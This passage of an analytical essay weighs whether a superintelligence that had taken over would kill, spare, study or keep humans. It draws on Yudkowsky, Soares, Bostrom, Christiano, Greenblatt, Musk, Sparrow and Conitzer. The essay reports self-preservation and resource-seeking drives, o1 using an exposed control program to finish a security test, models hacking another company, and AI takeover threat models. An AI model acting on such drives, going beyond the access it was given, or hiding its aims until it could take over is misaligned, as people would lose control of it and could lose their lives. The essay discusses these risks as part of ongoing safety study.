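Anthropic's figures for programming are higher still. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's production code, despite the headline. Engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it is unclear how much more they achieve. Anthropic also studied about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25 per cent in seven months. People still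 directed the work, and users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

People can keep a good deal of leverage even when AI does a large share of the tasks. Suppose the 26 per cent were a share of working hours and Claude did all of it instantly. People would still have to work the other 74 hours in every 100, so this alone would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. Whoever did the remaining work could still halt research by refusing to do it, as Liu Cixin's ants brought work to a halt by refusing to do the delicate jobs. But only a few thousand specialists would have that leverage, and most people have never had a part in building AI.

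Nobody knows how long people will keep doing the rest. A share that rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months would soon reach 100 if the rise continued, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technology will advance without interruption. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since called for a slower pace, which they can still choose because people run the data centres.

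## Humans as raw material or obstacles

If machines ran the data centres as well, people's survival would depend on what the machines were trying to achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the danger in a 2008 paper, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He wrote that the AI does not hate or love you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...".

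Taken literally, the sentence describes a strange way to get atoms. All living human bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly as much as the coal the world mines in two or three weeks, and a machine could get the same elements from rock, air and sea. MIRI's *The Problem* repeats the sentence as a slogan and lists air, sunlight, water and food as other things a machine might want. A machine that took those could kill everyone without using their bodies as material.

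In this argument, uselessness only removes a reason for a superintelligence to spare people, whereas Tianqiao Chen treated redundancy as itself a reason to erase them. For Yudkowsky, the motive comes from the resources people take up and the harm they could still do.

### Why almost any goal calls for more energy

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't win games while it is off, and it plays better with more computing power. Every computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and usable energy, so having more of them helps with nearly any goal.

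The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two claims in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not start caring about people just because it became cleverer. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with very different final goals would still want many of the same means, including their own survival, better technology and more resources. Humans behave this way too. They have no instinct about what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pit mines because metal helps them get other things they want, as the online supplement to Yudkowsky's 2025 book points out in *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*

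Giving the machine a modest goal may not help. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. Suppose it is 99.9999 per cent sure, and turning a planet into measuring equipment would make it 99.99999 per cent sure. If nothing else matters to it, it would convert the planet for that small gain in certainty.

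A designer could tell the machine to stop once it was 99 per cent sure it had achieved its goal. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), replies that a machine built to limit its effort might build another without that limit, since that could be the easiest way to finish. This shows only that a limit on effort could fail. A machine that is satisfied with either a harmless method or a dangerous one has no particular reason to choose the dangerous one.

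Yudkowsky's simpler reply is that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies want machines that can cure cancer, and he thinks a machine that gives up easily will not cure it.

As evidence, he describes a security test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a bug kept the target computer from starting. o1 searched the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the text.

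The o1 case supports his claim that training on hard problems produces persistence. It is weaker evidence about what a machine would want after finishing its task, because o1 was still doing the one the testers had set. But the argument requires only one AI that wants the Sun, provided the others don't stop it.

### Heat, fuel and darkness

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's supplement, they say the central points in their replies to optimists are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI doesn't care and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

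The most direct side effect is heat. An industry that doubled humanity's present energy use 12 or 13 times would match the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and almost all of the energy would end up as heat. A planet gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so twice the heat would raise the average surface temperature, now about 288 degrees above absolute zero, to roughly

288 × 2<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 342

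That is a rise from about 15 to about 70 degrees Celsius, even if nothing in the atmosphere changed. The oceans could help cool the machinery for a while, and the supplement describes a scenario in which an AI boils them off for this purpose.

MIRI thinks a self-copying industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. For this to happen in four months, the industry would have to double about every ten days, whereas the world economy now takes more than twenty years. It would also need fusion or power sent down from space, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. The speed is speculative, but unless something stopped the growth, a slower pace would only postpone the problem.

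Living things are also fuel. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he had not checked the figure for years. The figure is about right for land, where an average square metre receives some 16 million joules of sunlight a day and carries nearly 4 kilograms of carbon in living plants, which would release about 140 million joules if burned.

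Burning every forest would give a superintelligence only about as much energy as the land receives from sunlight in nine days. In less than a ten-thousandth of a second, the Sun gives off as much energy as all life on Earth stores. Soares answers that the machine can harvest both sunlight and forests, so long as it gets more energy from the forests than it uses to harvest them.

Later the machine might surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Soares expects the Earth to freeze in its shadow, but the collectors would give off infrared radiation, which could keep the planet warm or even overheat it. Plants cannot live on infrared, so the food supply would fail in either case.

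A superintelligence might use people as raw material even if they were useful to it. Soares observes that farmers keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something people want more, and that herds may collapse if people learn to grow meat in laboratories. He expects a capable enough AI to take a human trading partner apart once it can build a better one from the same atoms.

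### People who could build a rival

Soares thinks even a superintelligence indifferent to humans would have a reason to kill them, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might be helpless against the first, but the second could be a serious competitor. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever while they tried to evade surveillance.

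One reader of his essay disputed the comparison, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. The machine could also concentrate on the advanced chips and large supply of electricity needed to build a superintelligence. Chip factories are large, few and easy to find. Destroying them would remove most of the threat and leave people alive, though with much less technology.

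Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who did early work on training AI with human feedback, also thinks humans would pose little threat to a very powerful machine. In a comment on the same essay, he estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He worries more about weak AI systems, which might carry out threats to make people back down or have no other way to be sure of winning.

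A superintelligence would have the most reason to attack people as a threat early on, when they could still defeat it. It would also need them most then, to run power stations and repair its hardware, so it might spare technicians while attacking the army. Once it had its own robots, people would be less useful and less threatening, and their survival would depend more on the resources needed to keep them alive.

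### The price of sunlight

Many optimists think keeping humans alive would take too few resources to matter. Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 post against effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some of them argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone.

The Earth blocks sunlight with a disc of radius R, and at its distance d from the Sun the light has spread over a sphere of radius d. The share it intercepts is therefore

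πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup>)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

with both distances in metres. That is about one part in 2.2 billion. A machine that collected all the rest would give up less than a billionth of its income by sparing the Earth.

Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which was then about 170 billion dollars. The result is 77 dollars, and Arnault doesn't give that amount to every stranger who would like it, though Yudkowsky is not accusing him of meanness. Arnault could spend 77 dollars on an expensive cookie, but his wealth does not make him want any particular cookie. If he spent his fortune on random 77-dollar purchases, he would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to buy.

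Keeping people alive would take about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of everything the machine could have. If it has no use for people and they pose no threat, it spares their sunlight only if it values them more than that fraction of its resources. The optimists are right that very little regard for people would be enough, but Yudkowsky is right that the machine must have some. Zhao Tingyang's condition of nearly boundless energy would not protect people from a machine that had none.

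The machine could kill everyone just by continuing to build, so the effort of removing people, which protects them in some cases, would not protect them here. Sparing them would take some work. According to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another part of the supplement, keeping a gap in the collectors aligned with the Earth would be awkward, because collectors closer to the Sun have to orbit faster than the Earth does. The machine would also have to aim the infrared radiation away from the planet.

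A superintelligence that cared about humans could grow food for all eight billion of them with only about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune would be about 4 cents.

The comparison with Arnault can also give some reason for hope. Most people with $170 billion would pay $77 to stop a stranger from dying in front of them because they care a little about strangers, and Christiano thinks an AI might care a little about humans too.

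### How much kindness would be enough

Christiano guesses that a machine would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by letting humans die. He thinks the main loss from sparing them would be a delay of perhaps a month or so, because the machine would have to expand more carefully to keep the Earth habitable. That is very short compared with the time it would take to settle other galaxies.

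Sparing humans would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even slight kindness could be enough reason to do it. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about 100 dollars. People already spend far more than that on protecting nature, and they make small sacrifices for gods they don't believe in and for characters in novels. Christiano also argues that humans ended up caring a little about weak creatures even though evolution did not select for that kindness. Humans are only one example, but he thinks it is enough to make it unreasonable to be nearly certain that a machine would be unkind.

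He expects an AI's preferences to be messy as well, which would give kindness more chances to appear. Suppose a machine has 1,000 unrelated preferences, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of protecting people. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63 per cent

This depends on the preferences being unrelated. If the same training process shaped them all, they could all miss people in the same way.

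Soares answers that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it care a lot, because the hard part is choosing the right thing for it to care about, and caring slightly about the wrong thing helps nobody. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But such an AI might replace humans with an improved version, which he counts as killing them.

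He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that loved humanity might still edit people, much as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might hold society to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They add that the AI would have other preferences too, which would distort its kind ones.

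In another exchange, Christiano replied to Soares that ordinary kindness involves asking others what they want. Someone who wants to help a group of creatures will try another plan if they plainly hate the first. People do not need a complete theory of what is good for a neighbour to see that she would rather not die.

Their disagreement is partly about how a machine would care. Somebody who loves roses may replace a sickly bush with a better one, but nobody treats a friend that way. A second reader of Soares's essay suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn a rule against trampling on existing creatures. Such an AI would feel no need to create humans, and the same rule would lead it to leave an octopus civilisation alone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar comparison, and adds that a machine with a big enough advantage could guard against any danger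 from the people it spared using few of its resources.

Training would be more likely to instil a rule of this kind than a full account of human happiness, because the rule is simpler and human writing mentions it constantly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a preference would survive once the AI began to examine and change itself, though nobody has been able to test this on a superintelligence.

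Christiano and others also think an AI might spare people because of an absent third party, as in Zhang Xiaoyu's contract. It might one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or it might suspect that its victory was a simulation run by someone who rewards merciful winners. Soares allows that an AI might sell stored human minds to aliens, but finds most arguments of this sort confused. These arguments also give people little to plan around, because nobody knows whether the aliens exist or what they would pay for.

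### Reviewers of the book

The national security website Lawfare praised the book's persuasive prose but called its central thesis "unproven". Its reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first question matters most for the claim about raw material. If developers can give a machine even a little of the right regard for people, the sunlight calculation would favour sparing them.

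80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists other critiques whose titles suggest that they challenge the evidence and the standard a safe machine has to meet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like an AI's motivations have to be for it to be safe. They may not have to be very human-like if people only need the machine to leave them their food and light.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect people to live well on their investments after work disappears, called their critique "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The charge of unfalsifiability fits some parts of the argument better than others. Nobody can observe what a superintelligence does with the Sun until it is too late to change course. But researchers can test whether today's models keep their apparent kindness when nobody seems to be watching, or when a task rewards cruelty. The results would be some evidence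 of how much regard a later machine might have for people, although MIRI warns that a system could behave well until it had a real chance to take over.

### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to quantify these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AIs had already seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive at the time would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He counts it as death if an AI rewires someone into a very different person without consent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

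Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that a completely indifferent AI with no outside incentives would kill everyone, probably through industrial expansion. But he thinks keeping people alive would very likely delay that expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, and would take well below a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. He sees about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive.

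Christiano then considers why a small motive to spare people might not be enough. The AI might be impatient. If it judged that a month's delay reduced the value of everything by 1 per cent, waiting a month to spare people would lose ten million times as much as giving up a billionth of that value. Several AIs might also be racing one another. If two AIs doubled their industry every month and one waited a month to protect the oceans, it would have half as much industry as its rival, and a third of the total instead of half. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

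An AI might even want people to live and never get round to arranging it. Large organisations often neglect cheap things that nobody in them is responsible for. Greenblatt gives all these failures together a chance of about 20 per cent, which he lowers to 15 because some AIs might care about people a good deal more. That leaves

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72 per cent

as the chance that a motive exists and is enough. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, so he ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

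He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because an AI positively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps through a strange preference it picked up in training. The takeover itself adds another 5 per cent in the cases where industry has not already killed everyone. An AI might release a disease to make victory more certain, or kill survivors to hold on to power. It might also spare people because it needs human allies for a time. Together these risks come to about 23 per cent, which he rounds up to 25. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die anyway, so the total is

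25 + 0.75 × 35 ≈ 51 per cent

or about half.

Greenblatt's conclusion depends most on his estimate of an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare humans, which he supports mainly by judgement. One reader accepted his reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 12 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the chance that a motive exists and is enough falls from 72 per cent to about 10, and mass death from industry becomes the likely result. People who agree on nearly every other step, including how much an AI would lose by leaving humans sunlight, can therefore expect opposite outcomes.

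In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two in three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20 per cent.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively soon, and that figure allows for the possibility that no takeover happens. Greenblatt puts the chance at only about 25 per cent even if a takeover does happen.

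He doubts that such differences should change what people do now, since survivors would still have lost control of the future. Another reader of Soares's essay disagrees, arguing that most people care much more about whether they and their families live than about who gets the distant galaxies.

Humans could survive in very different conditions, however. Greenblatt thinks an AI would need more resources to keep the Earth in good condition than to keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Storing their scanned brains on computers would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of its resources. An AI that barely cared about humans might choose whichever of the three options used the fewest resources.

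## Humans as objects of curiosity, specimens or pets

An AI that felt no kindness toward people might still want to watch them. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX and the AI company xAI, has hoped for this since April 2023, when he announced plans for a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He told the television host Tucker Carlson that such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe", Roth reported in The Verge.

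People who interest a machine are useful to it even if they do no work, because it learns by studying them. Their safety then depends on how much it still wants to learn, and on whether it could learn the same things more easily without them.

### More interesting than rocks

Musk set out his argument at length in February 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious about everything in it.
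2. One of the things it would want to know is what becomes of humanity.
3. Getting rid of humans would gain it only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells.
4. It would lose the information associated with humanity, including how people would have developed.
5. It would therefore keep humans and help them to spread.

Musk says an AI would find Earth more interesting than Mars, which he calls rather boring because it has only rocks. He doesn't expect people to stay in charge, since he thinks nobody could control machines with a million times as much intelligence as all living things. He calls his hopes for a curious AI probabilities, not certainties.

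Musk repeated the argument to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in an interview released on 20 October 2026. In an edited Chinese version by Huxiu (2026), *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* ("Musk on Superintelligence and Embodied Intelligence"), he predicts that a superintelligence would observe people from a distance, as people observe chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. A shorter report by Kuai Keji (2026), *马斯克发出惊人预言* ("Musk Makes a Startling Prediction"), adds that a curious AI might prefer to see humans keep developing and settle other planets.

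Musk is right that a superintelligence would gain little by removing people. If it already had billions of identical robots, it would learn almost nothing from a few more.

But the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that an AI could turn the same atoms into something more interesting than humans. Musk answered that copies of one robot are dull. The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different. Humans would have to be more interesting than every alternative, not just more interesting than rocks.

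That reply is slightly too strong, because an AI with many planets could pursue many projects at once. Suppose it has 1,000 planets, including the Earth, and can think of 900 projects more interesting than humanity. It can start all 900 elsewhere and leave the Earth alone. If it can think of 1,000, it has a better use for every planet. Musk's argument therefore works only if the AI runs out of better ideas before it runs out of planets, which seems unlikely for a mind far more imaginative than humans. No machine designed humanity, so humanity might produce surprises that a designed creature would not. But a machine that wanted such surprises could also start life on other planets and let it evolve.

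Yudkowsky and Soares's general reply to optimists is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. The same argument applies to a curious superintelligence, because feeding eight billion people forever would be an inefficient way to learn as much as possible.

Curiosity can also end once its question is answered. In 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student studying ancient glaciers, wanted to know the age of a bristlecone pine in Nevada. The Forest Service let him cut it down, and he counted nearly 4,900 rings. He had killed the oldest tree anyone had dated. Zvi points out that an AI curious about where humanity will go could most easily settle the question by making the answer "nowhere".

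Musk told Patel that if the universe is a simulation, whoever runs it will probably switch it off when it gets boring. People whom a superintelligence kept because it found them interesting would face the same risk. To avoid it, they would have to keep surprising a mind that was getting better at predicting them.

Being interesting does not guarantee good treatment either. When Patel pointed out that humans study the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it, Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. That is true, but chimpanzees are still endangered, and most of those in West Africa live outside protected areas. Scientists' interest in chimpanzees has often harmed them. American laboratories infected them with hepatitis viruses and HIV because they closely resemble humans, and the US National Institutes of Health stopped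 supporting invasive research on them only in 2015.

Fortune (2023) responded to Musk's plan for a "maximally curious" AI by citing Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". In the story, a supercomputer destroys humanity but spares five people, whom it finds very interesting, so that it can torture them forever.

Musk's remarks about aliens fit badly with his hopes. *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* ("The Cult of AI and Ubiquitous Simulation"; Vedomosti, 2026) reports that in a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, he guessed that aliens might stay away because humans are too primitive. He compared them to people on a boat who glance at an island of chimpanzees and sail on because there is nothing to talk about, according to *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* ("Musk Says Superintelligence Will Far Surpass Humans"; iFeng, 2026). If advanced beings would not stop to look at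 humans, it is hard to see why a superintelligence would want to watch them for ever. Musk could reply that the sailors leave the chimpanzees unharmed, but they do so out of indifference, which would not protect the chimpanzees if someone wanted the island.

In the same interview he also argued that civilisation should keep humans as a safety net, because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. He therefore rejects the idea, which Kenh14 attributes to Liu Cixin, that humanity is only the program that starts the computer. A young machine civilisation might well want a backup that does not run on chips. But it would need the backup less as it proved reliable itself, and humans might be slow to restore what it had lost. Musk says that Europe took about 500 years to surpass Roman technology after much of the knowledge had disappeared.

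### Humans as evidence about aliens

People who debate online whether an indifferent AI would spare humanity sometimes argue that it might keep humans to help it predict how aliens would behave. A superintelligence that planned to spread through the galaxy might meet other civilizations, and humans would be the only technological species it had studied. They would therefore be its best evidence of how evolved creatures fight, trade and build machines. This motive is more practical than the curiosity Musk proposes, since a good prediction could help the AI avoid a war.

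The evidence is less useful if the machine never meets another civilisation. Musk told Tablet that civilisations may miss one another because they exist at different times. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and a civilisation that lasted 10 million years would have existed for about 1/1,400 of that time. Still, a machine with billions of years ahead might expect to meet another civilisation eventually, and could take the time to prepare.

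To learn about individual humans, a superintelligence could manage with a small sample. If it tested n people chosen at random to estimate what fraction of people would share food with a stranger, its answer would usually be within about 1/√n of the truth. That margin is one percentage point with 10,000 people and about a thousandth of a point with eight billion, an improvement that few purposes would require. The sample could also sustain itself by breeding. All living Przewalski's horses, the wild horses of Central Asia, descend from about a dozen caught in the wild, and zoos bred them back from near extinction.

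Humanity would give a superintelligence only one example of a civilisation to study, and keeping all eight billion people alive would not provide a second. Humans living under its rule would also be poor evidence about independent aliens, much as a caged tiger shows little about how tigers hunt. The most informative part of human history may be the period before people built the superintelligence, and it could preserve that period in records.

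A superintelligence might keep some people alive to answer new questions that existing records don't cover. But if it could copy human brains accurately, it could rerun history without coal, or with the continents in different places, and compare thousands of civilisations instead of studying one. On Restrepo's figures, simulating everyone now alive would take a negligible share of the computing power the world might one day have. The superintelligence would then have little need for living people.

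Simulated people might also suffer. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that an AI might create trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology, then destroy them once it had learned enough, as scientists kill laboratory rats after an experiment. In that case, people would be worse off for being useful to study.

### The pets of a kind owner

Affection is a safer reason to be kept than curiosity, because an owner who loves her dog keeps feeding it even after she has learned everything about it. Minsky had affection in mind when he made his remark about pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) traces the remark to Brad Darrach's 1970 article in Life magazine. Minsky told Darrach that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would "survive at their sufferance", and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to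 keep us as pets." The wording may not be exact, because Minsky believed that Darrach had misquoted him elsewhere in the article, on how soon machines would match people.

Tianqiao Chen doubted that a machine would keep pets at all, because it lacks an owner's emotional needs. Sparrow supposes that it would be fond of people, and argues that they would still be its slaves. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom freedom means not being at anyone's mercy. The argument has six steps:

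1. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make.
2. Interference is arbitrary unless something forces the stronger party to respect the other's interests, as the other judges them.
3. Only the weaker party's power to contest decisions, and in the end to overthrow whoever makes them, can do this.
4. Humans could not contest a superintelligence's decisions, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
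5. It would therefore dominate them, however kindly it treated them.
6. People whom someone dominates are not free.

People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks humans would fail it with a superintelligence. He expects them to work to please it, as cats and dogs please their owners to get fed. A slave is in a similar position even if his master never beats him and lets him go wherever he likes, because he still has to watch the master's mood.

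Sparrow argues that people could be unfree under a friendly AI even if it asked what they wanted and carried it out, like a civil servant. Citizens are free under a government, he says, only if it has to give way when it fails to persuade them, and an AI that consulted people by choice could stop at any time. He accepts that a machine designed to be incapable of wanting to harm people would not take away their freedom. But he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and fears that fixed goals could also go wrong if the machine's idea of people's interests differed from their own.

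Children and hospital patients also depend on other people's goodwill, and few would call them slaves. A father could starve his small daughter, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot contest what the surgeon does. But neighbours and courts can stop the father, and a medical board can stop the surgeon. The dependence is also temporary, since the girl will grow up and the patient, who agreed to the operation, will wake up in a few hours. People accept such dependence partly because of these checks and limits, which supports Sparrow's third step. No court could restrain a superintelligence, and humans would not grow up to be its equals.

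Suppose a shipwreck leaves the father and daughter alone on an island. By Pettit's definition he dominates her completely, since nobody can stop him. Yet if he loves her, her life may go well, and would certainly go worse without him. "Slave" seems the wrong word for her, even though the definition applies.

To show that becoming an AI's pet would be a disaster, Sparrow therefore needs the further premise that the loss of freedom outweighs whatever the kind owner provides. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether domination by a friendly AI would be so bad. The comparison with God is awkward for Sparrow, because an almighty god would dominate everyone, yet many believers find their dependence comforting. But they also believe that God is good by nature, which no engineer can promise about a machine.

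Sparrow concedes that people might sometimes have reason to agree to become an AI's pets. A man dying of cancer, for example, might reasonably accept a kind master who could cure him. But humanity has another option, because it could decide not to build the machine. Sparrow advises reconsidering whether to research AI at all if there is a real risk of superintelligence, and to support this advice he needs to show only that the loss of freedom counts heavily.

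### How keepers reshape what they keep

Owners may love their animals and still breed them into shapes that harm them. People bred bulldogs to have faces so flat that many struggle to breathe, and heads so large that most mothers need a caesarean because the puppies do not fit through the pelvis. Zvi similarly worries that a curious AI might rework humanity to make it as interesting as possible, and he doubts that people would enjoy living through this.

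Keepers can also change what animals want. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, allowing only the tamest to reproduce. By the tenth generation, nearly a fifth of the pups whimpered for human attention and licked their keepers like dogs. Ten human generations take about 250 years, though gene editing could be faster. Humans bred in the same way might adore the superintelligence that owned them and be happy. Their happiness would be real, but it would be a poor reason for people today to want that future, because their owner would have bred them to like it.

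Zoos often have to put the species before the individual, though they do not breed for tameness in this way. In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because his genes were already common in the European breeding programme, which made him surplus to the effort to preserve giraffes. The slight kindness that Christiano hopes for might similarly preserve humanity without protecting any particular person.

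### Humans who serve ants

Even a keeper that cared about each human might not know what was good for them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this by putting humans in the keeper's place. He supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and asks what success would look like by the ants' own standards. He answers with seven short memoirs by humans devoted to ants.

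In one memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside colonies one at a time, and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans. Conitzer thinks the ants would consider this worse than having no humans, if they could understand it. But they could not have foreseen it, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

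In another memoir, the rules prevent such surprises by limiting humans to actions that the ants can recognise. The humans discover that a fungus is killing the colonies and steer infected ants away from the others. An antifungal drug would work much better, but the rules forbid it because ants could not understand it, and many colonies die.

In the last memoir, the humans may do whatever the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what that is. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. At 99.5 per cent of that speed, an ant would age one year while about ten passed at home. Nobody can ask the ants, and an ant that could form an opinion about space travel would be a very different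 creature, so there may be no right answer.

Conitzer concludes that no version seems completely satisfactory. If the ants allow only what they understand, they lose most of the help that humans could give, but if they allow more, they may get anteater farms or a Council that guesses. The Council might simply maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants. He suggests that doing the job really well might require answers to all the problems of philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. A superintelligence might discover such facts and act on them, but he notes that they might require humanity to die out gradually and make way for a society of lizards.

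The memoirs give more reason to worry about new opportunities than about basic needs. The fungus kills the colonies because the rules forbid the cure, even though the humans know the ants would be better off cured. A vet can likewise treat a dog's infection without knowing whether the dog wants antibiotics. Humans can ask questions and learn, so a superintelligence could explain far more to them than anyone could explain to an ant. Conitzer doubts that explanation would always be enough, since people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it.

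A superintelligence that cared about people could therefore probably keep them fed and healthy without first answering philosophical questions. It would find it harder to decide whether to stop them ageing, or whether to move them to another planet in bodies that could live there. It could ask them, as Christiano expects an AI with ordinary kindness to do. But people would know only what it had told them about the choice, and it would understand them so well that it could probably predict which explanation would make them agree.
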